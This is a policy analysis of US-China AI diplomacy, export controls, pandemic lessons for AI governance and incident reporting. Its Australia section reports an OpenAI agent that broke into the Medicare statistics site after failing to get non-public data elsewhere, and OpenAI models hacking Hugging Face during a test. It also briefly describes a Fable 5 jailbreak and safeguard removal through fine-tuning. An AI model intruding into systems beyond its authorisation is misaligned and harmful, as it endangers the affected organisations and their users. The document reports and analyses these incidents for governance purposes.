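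Washington also can't warn China about incidents it doesn't know about. A company has to notice the incident and tell its government, which then has to tell the other side. If each of these three steps happens in time in four cases out of five, only about half of all incidents lead to a prompt warning (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Requiring companies to report incidents quickly to their own government would therefore improve the channel without any further agreement with China.

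Responsibility is unclear for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may know nothing about it. The US government would have the information, so the channel would be more useful if the victim's government could also send an alert and ask for help.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, setting out a plan to compare testing methods (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither China's summary of the September agreement nor Xinhua's report from Shenzhen mentioned testing. The leaders' next chance to add detail is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

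### What the timing can show

Talks have followed both tighter and looser controls. The agreement to meet in Geneva came a month after Washington tightened controls, and the Beijing summit came four months after Washington opened the way for H200 sales. Washington also let Nvidia resume H20 sales in the summer of 2025, but no official AI talks followed that year. In June 2026 Washington ordered foreign access to two Anthropic models cut off, later lifting the order for one, and China still agreed to the incident channel in September.

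There have been four main rounds of tightening, too few to show much about whether controls help or hinder agreement: October 2022, October 2023, the winter and spring of 2024 to 2025, and November 2026. For a rough calculation, suppose that an AI agreement or a decision to hold talks follows a tightening within six months 60 per cent of the time if controls help and 30 per cent of the time if they hinder. The 2023 round led to the Geneva talks, and the first and third rounds led to nothing. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen counts as an agreement, this record is slightly more likely if controls help, by a ratio of 1.3 to 1. If it doesn't count, the record is more likely if they hinder, by 2.7 to 1. The result depends on that unpublished promise, and the six months after the latest rule have barely begun.

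The Shenzhen meeting is a weak test of how export controls affect agreement. On 10 November, six days before the chip rule, Bessent announced most of what he expected from the meeting, so the two sides had probably settled much of it by then. The rule may have more effect on the working-level meetings that follow, where officials have to decide how much to reveal.

The best evidence that export controls do not destroy cooperation is that China did not call off the AI talks, though it has suspended other talks over other disputes. In August 2022 it suspended climate and military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to the island. Beijing evidently regards chip controls as less serious than those disputes, or values the AI talks more than the ones it suspended.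 It also had to consider trade, because officials negotiated the incident channel alongside tariffs and rare earths. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders' earlier meetings had extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027. A Chinese government that wants to keep the truce has a reason to stay in AI talks even if it expects little from them.

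The evidence doesn't support McGuire's prediction any better. China has accepted talks and a way to exchange warnings, but no published limit on what it may build. It might have accepted the talks and warnings without any pressure, because a warning of an accident helps the country that receives it. McGuire could fairly reply that the American lead isn't yet large enough to test his theory. If so, no one can judge the theory until there have been years of tighter controls.

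More capable models may explain the return to talks better than either theory. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and held it back from general release. None of the partners that received the model was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Five weeks after the announcement, the two presidents agreed to a dialogue.

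In the formula, a dangerous new model raises S, the safety that an agreement would bring. If S rises from 5 to 8 and China thinks Washington is 80 per cent likely to comply, the agreement is worth 6.4, more than the cost of 6, even without relief from controls. The same explanation fits the Cold War, when governments agreed on a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis and on accident warnings after Chernobyl. The controls may also have had an indirect effect, by keeping Chinese labs from building such a model first and so leaving Beijing more worried about what American models could do.

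Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a different reason to talk, and it has little to do with reaching an agreement. The argument could win over American sceptics, but Chinese officials who read it will have another reason to send diplomats instead of engineers.

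### Agreements among more countries

A channel between two governments doesn't help a third government, as the Australian case shows. Several wider efforts could help, but most leave out the United States, China or both.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, includes government testing bodies from the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and other members, but not China. Rivalry may not be the only reason, since China had no equivalent institute at the time and presented an association of existing organisations as its counterpart only in February 2025. China's absence means that members can develop common tests for dangerous capabilities while Chinese developers, who make the most popular open-weight models, use different ones.

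On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. OpenAI's signature still matters because a company can warn the countries its model has harmed without waiting for its own government.

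On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, which Britain plans to pursue as G20 president in 2027 (Burnham's office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most. But the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

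The Trump administration treats talking to China as separate from accepting common rules. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The administration has some reason for caution, because a global rule that nobody can verify would place more restraint on countries whose courts and newspapers expose violations. But this is an argument for starting with rules that others can check, such as requiring companies to report incidents, because the victims of an unreported intrusion may discover it themselves.

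Chinese officials take the opposite position. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that Beijing would also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI...*). Beijing risks little by making this offer while it expects Washington to refuse. It has not said publicly which limits on its own models it would accept.

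The United States objects to outside limits on American companies, and lifting the chip controls would not change that. Even if the controls make China less willing to sign a global agreement, lifting them would not produce one unless the United States also wanted it.

### Comparing AI talks with other talks

American and Chinese officials also meet about illegal drugs, online fraud and the repatriation of migrants, and Xi praised the results in Shenzhen. If officials hold fewer AI meetings after a new chip rule but as many meetings on drugs as before, the rule is probably the cause. If both decline, relations have worsened generally. To make this comparison, researchers would need each meeting's date and subjects, and the attendees' ranks and specialties. Either government could publish this without revealing what anyone said.

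Testing McGuire's prediction requires seeing whether pressure changes what China will accept. Washington could offer to ease one control if China takes one step that outsiders can check, such as testing every model above an agreed size before releasing its weights. If Beijing agrees to a step it had refused without that relief, the controls have given Washington leverage. If it agrees with no relief on offer, as it did with the incident channel, shared danger is the more likely reason. If it refuses even generous relief, the negotiators' records would help show whether it doubted that Washington would keep its word or wanted no limits.

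## Which pandemic lessons apply to AI?

People who want governments to cooperate on AI often cite COVID-19 as a warning or a guide. How far the comparison holds depends on how each danger spreads, what protects against it, and whether governments fear it more than they fear one another.

### How the two dangers differ

A virus travels with infected people, so officials can stop some of it at airports. But an AI model's weights are a file that can be copied perfectly. If a government blocks 99 per cent of 1,000 attempts to download an open-weight model, the ten people who succeed can each make more copies the same day. A hosted model, which runs on its developer's own servers, is much easier to contain because users never hold the weights and the developer can cut everyone off within hours. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also cause harm abroad without being copied.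 For example, an agent running on an American company's servers can break into a computer in Canberra.

Vaccinating a person gives some protection to their neighbours, and a software fix can protect strangers even better. When the developers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, users in every country are safe from it once they install the update. But a fix to Firefox does not protect a badly written government website, which only its owner can fix.

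Vaccine doses were scarce in 2021, so a government that kept them could justify doing so by pointing to its own unprotected elderly. Software patches, warnings and test methods cost almost nothing to copy, and a country doesn't make its own people safer by withholding a patch. But chips and skilled security staff are scarce, so governments could still compete for them in an emergency.

An AI model that finds software flaws can help users repair or exploit them, so sharing one is more like sharing a virus sample than donating a vaccine, which can't be used against the donor. Vaccine makers need virus samples, but a hostile laboratory could misuse them, so countries send them only to known laboratories.

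The experience of COVID-19 is a better guide to AI dangers that threaten every government, such as an AI agent that escapes human control or a criminal with a powerful model, than to espionage or war. Governments quarrelled throughout the pandemic, but none of them wanted the virus at home. They do want AI that can hack, and their intelligence agencies want to use it against one another.

### Who gets to use a powerful model

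Anthropic faced a version of the vaccine-sharing problem in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Through Project Glasswing, those organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

Suppose a popular program has 100 serious flaws and the model can find them all. If the program's developers use the model for a month and repair 80, attackers who later get an equally good model will find only the remaining 20. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can look for all 100 while the developers are still finding and repairing them. Giving defenders a head start therefore protects the program's users everywhere, including in countries with no Glasswing partner. The head start doesn't protect a health ministry whose own system has 50 flaws, unless someone lets the ministry use such a model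 or checks the system on its behalf.

Vaccines would have been much less useful to a country that received them late, but access to the best AI model may matter less to cyber defenders. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Protective Security Policy Framework advisory, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, warned of a "vulnerability storm" in which AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous. Agencies can deal with many of these weaknesses by replacing old software and installing updates.

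#### The order of 12 June

Two months after Glasswing began, the US government restricted access much more abruptly, with an order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

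The legal tool was export control. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did when it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. The law on deemed exports already covered foreigners inside the country. Applying it to Fable 5 was a large step, because users of an online model receive only its answers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

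The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though it expected someone eventually would.

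This account comes from a company that had just lost the use of its best products, and the government may have known more than it told Anthropic. A short suspension can be a sensible precaution while officials investigate. But nationality was a poor way to decide whom to cut off. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order also excluded foreign engineers who could have helped fix the problem. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

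The order also didn't benefit Americans as a vaccine export ban might have. Italians could use the doses that Italy blocked from going to Australia in 2021, but Americans also lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic shut it off. The only possible gain was keeping attackers from using the model, and that gain was small if they could do the same things with a competitor's model.

The order, as Anthropic describes it, made no exception for allied governments, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The US government withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Accounts differ on who could use Mythos 5 after that, so the withdrawal may not have restored all the access foreign defenders had lost.

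The episode exposed a weakness that promises of AI access share with promises of vaccines. A company can sign a contract in good faith to supply foreign users, but its government can still stop the supply. Developing countries that want dependable access to AI would therefore need either a commitment from the supplier's government or a model they can run themselves. In July, after OpenAI models broke into another company, Australian experts called for better access to and control of the country's own AI, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*.

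### Why Australia waited three months for a warning

The pandemic also showed that other countries need to hear about a danger early. That lesson was tested in the same month, when an OpenAI agent breached the statistics site for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

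The warning took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office:

| What held it up | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The warning was moving through the Australian government | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning to a public address for reporting security problems, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it four days later.

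The harm was small, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the site held combined figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data was not behind "a particularly high fence". His remark supports the earlier advice to Australian agencies to fix basic weaknesses before buying the most advanced AI. But if the agent had damaged a hospital system, a three-month delay would have been disastrous.

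#### Fear of penalties or a missing duty?

OpenAI's explanation is that it wanted more facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had since learned to warn people even with partial information. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

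There is little evidence that OpenAI delayed because it feared penalties, although a company under public attack would likely offer innocent explanations. OpenAI did report the breach, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which suggests the company was not trying to hide it.

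The lack of a duty to report better explains the late warning. Rules on reporting cyber incidents mostly bind the organisation that suffers an intrusion, and Services Australia didn't know it had suffered one. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. But White reports that Australian privacy commissioner Carly Kind thinks AI companies have largely ignored cybersecurity rules that already apply to them. OpenAI might therefore have overlooked some obligations, though Kind did not say which rule would have required an earlier warning.

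A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to warn Australia within 24 hours of recording the breach, the warning would have arrived about 28 days sooner. A staffed emergency contact could have saved most of the nine days lost inside the government. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done, and a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident cannot shorten that period.

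As with Medicare, detection was late in a case involving OpenAI. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described how OpenAI models had accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice for a week, by which time others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. OpenAI has since been using about 7,000 processors to search its records for similar incidents, at more than $500,000 a day, and has warned over 100 organisations. Just as a health ministry has to pay for laboratories to get early warning of an outbreak, AI companies have to pay to monitor their agents if they are to detect incidents and report them.

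The reporting duty would also have to apply to companies directly, because governments using a link such as the US-Chinese incident channel can share only what companies have told them.

#### Penalties that don't discourage reporting

Fear of penalties may matter more next time. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly rebuked OpenAI and announced that an inquiry would consider criminal charges. By November the government was planning a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A review had also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

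South Africa complained with some justice that travel bans punished it for reporting Omicron, a variant it had merely discovered. OpenAI's own agent broke into the Medicare site, so a penalty would be fairer. It could still discourage the next company from reporting. Write F for the penalty for the incident itself, H for the extra penalty for hiding it, and q for the chance that someone discovers a hidden incident. A company that cares only about money will report if

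F < q × (F + H), or H > F × (1 − q)/q

If half of all hidden incidents are discovered, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed the penalty for the incident itself. If only one in 20 is discovered, it has to be more than 19 times as large, or more than $190 million when the incident penalty is $10 million. Intrusions that leave no obvious damage are probably unlikely to be discovered, as Kwon conceded about this one.

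A government can solve this more cheaply by lowering F for companies that report promptly, or by raising q through outside inspections of their records. The Australian proposals partly do both. A company that had taken reasonable steps could report an accident without admitting to the new offence, though a careless company would still have reason not to report one. The regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models.

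The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" in timing and method. It recommends that the government consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour (actions that an AI system's users did not intend), as well as intrusions, by set deadlines. This would cover near misses, which are less embarrassing for companies to report and may reveal a fault before it does damage. The review also criticises the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attackers. Because nobody was sure how novel the incident was, officials did not consider its wider implications early.

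### Does a crisis make agreement possible?

A sudden danger sometimes persuades governments to accept rules they had resisted. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that AI governance may need such a shock. They see little chance of enforceable agreements in normal times. The United States doesn't want to constrain its industry, China can't accept inspections of confidential model weights, and countries without frontier models fear losing access to them. A serious AI failure could make inaction worse for governments than agreement, but they would have to act quickly, so they should prepare now.

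Proposed preparations for an AI crisis include draft treaties that governments could adopt at short notice, with agreed limits on the most dangerous uses. AI safety institutes would have authority to act in an emergency, and companies would have tested ways to shut down a model or distribute a fix. Diplomats and technical experts would need contacts in other countries before a crisis began.

There is some historical evidence that crises can lead to international agreement when there is earlier work to build on. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks, known as Basel III, and regulators could move fairly fast because they already had a committee and two earlier sets of rules. The convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl also drew on existing guidelines. But agreement followed in both cases, and counting only such cases overstates how often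 crises lead to agreement.

COVID-19 is the hardest case for the argument, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves call the response disjointed. Governments already had binding rules on reporting outbreaks, an international health agency and an agreement on sharing influenza vaccines. They still hoarded COVID-19 vaccines, and more than six years after the pandemic began they have not finished the treaty meant to prevent a repeat. Preparation was not enough, for at least two reasons that matter for AI.

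One lesson is that plans made for a specific crisis may not fit the one that occurs. Governments had prepared for an influenza pandemic, but COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus. Similarly, a draft AI treaty written to address biological weapons might be useless after an AI agent disables a power grid. Emergency agreements would be more reliable if they covered duties that nearly any crisis requires, such as warning other countries, preserving records and naming a contact who can be reached at any hour.

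The pandemic, unlike Chernobyl, created a shortage just when countries needed to cooperate. An AI crisis may or may not create one. Governments would have little reason to hoard a patch that stops an attack, but they might well compete for computing power, specialists or access to the best defensive model. The June order is an early sign of what a worried government may do. Washington imposed it after learning of a possible jailbreak, though no disaster had occurred.

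Australia's response to the Medicare breach fits the more hopeful view, on a small scale. Less than seven weeks after Albanese disclosed the breach, his government announced plans for a regulator, with independent testing by Australia's existing AI Safety Institute. But Australia was changing its own laws, which is much easier than getting rivals to agree. The United States and China also agreed to an incident channel in September without waiting for a catastrophe, so the deadlock was less complete than the Chatham House paper suggests, at least for modest measures.

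### Can restricting models make people less safe?

Countries that can't rely on access to hosted models may turn to open-weight ones. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could increase the danger the restrictions are meant to reduce. Gomes cites research that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. In other countries, an open-weight model small enough for ordinary servers may be the only one a government can control. If restrictions remove that option and there is no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use smuggled chips, unapproved services and foreign suppliers that nobody monitors.

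The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that people evade limits on hardware. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those employees were breaking workplace rules, and most of them probably wanted help with their work. Neither example shows what happens when a developer keeps a dangerous model's weights private.

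Gomes also points out that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold. In 2024, researchers removed the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model by using the company's service to train it on as few as ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. They did the same to an open-weight model. But a company that hosts a model can inspect customers' training examples, close accounts and change the service. The developer can do none of this after someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model.

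The strongest reply to Gomes is that nobody can recall released weights. Anthropic was able to shut off two models for all its users when the government told it to. If it had published the weights, it could have shut off the models on its own servers but not the copies, which would last as long as anyone kept them. A mistaken release is therefore harder to reverse than a mistaken restriction, which can end after 18 days.

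A calculation shows when this makes waiting worthwhile. Suppose releasing a model's weights brings benefits worth 5 points, or 3 if the developer first spends six months testing it as a hosted model. Suppose also that the model has a probability p of having a hidden ability that would lead to 100 points of harm through misuse, and that the tests would reveal it in time to stop the release. Immediate release is worth 5 − 100p, and waiting is worth 3 × (1 − p), so waiting is better whenever p is above about 2 per cent. If the tests often miss dangerous abilities, the advantage of waiting shrinks.

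By the same reasoning, withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable open model is already available, and it leaves legitimate users with one less choice. Gomes's argument is therefore convincing for abilities that have already spread, but much less so for new ones at the frontier, where even a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix their software.

Instead of a choice between open and closed models, Gomes proposes controls built into the hardware. Chips would confirm what kind of work they were doing, and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. This could help with large training runs, which need thousands of specialised processors. It would do less about the small models Gomes wants poorer countries to have, because those run on ordinary computers without these controls. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware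 is a problem during the transition. Supervised access to hosted models is available sooner, but after June 2026 other governments have reason to ask who could switch it off.

### Lessons that carry over and lessons that fail

| Lesson from pandemics | Does it apply to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A delay is useful only if people prepare during it | Yes | Early access to Mythos Preview helped because developers repaired their software |
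| Countries should arrange early warning before an emergency | Yes | Victims may not notice an intrusion, and a warning can go astray |
| Punishing those who report discourages reporting | In part | The company may be at fault, so prompt reporting should reduce the penalty without removing it |
| Countries should share what protects them | In part | Patches and warnings can go to everyone, but a model that finds flaws can also help attackers |
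| Closing borders can keep a danger out until protection arrives | In part | Developers can cut off hosted models, but nobody can recall released weights |
| A government may serve its own most vulnerable people first | No, for patches and warnings | Sharing them leaves no less for people at home |
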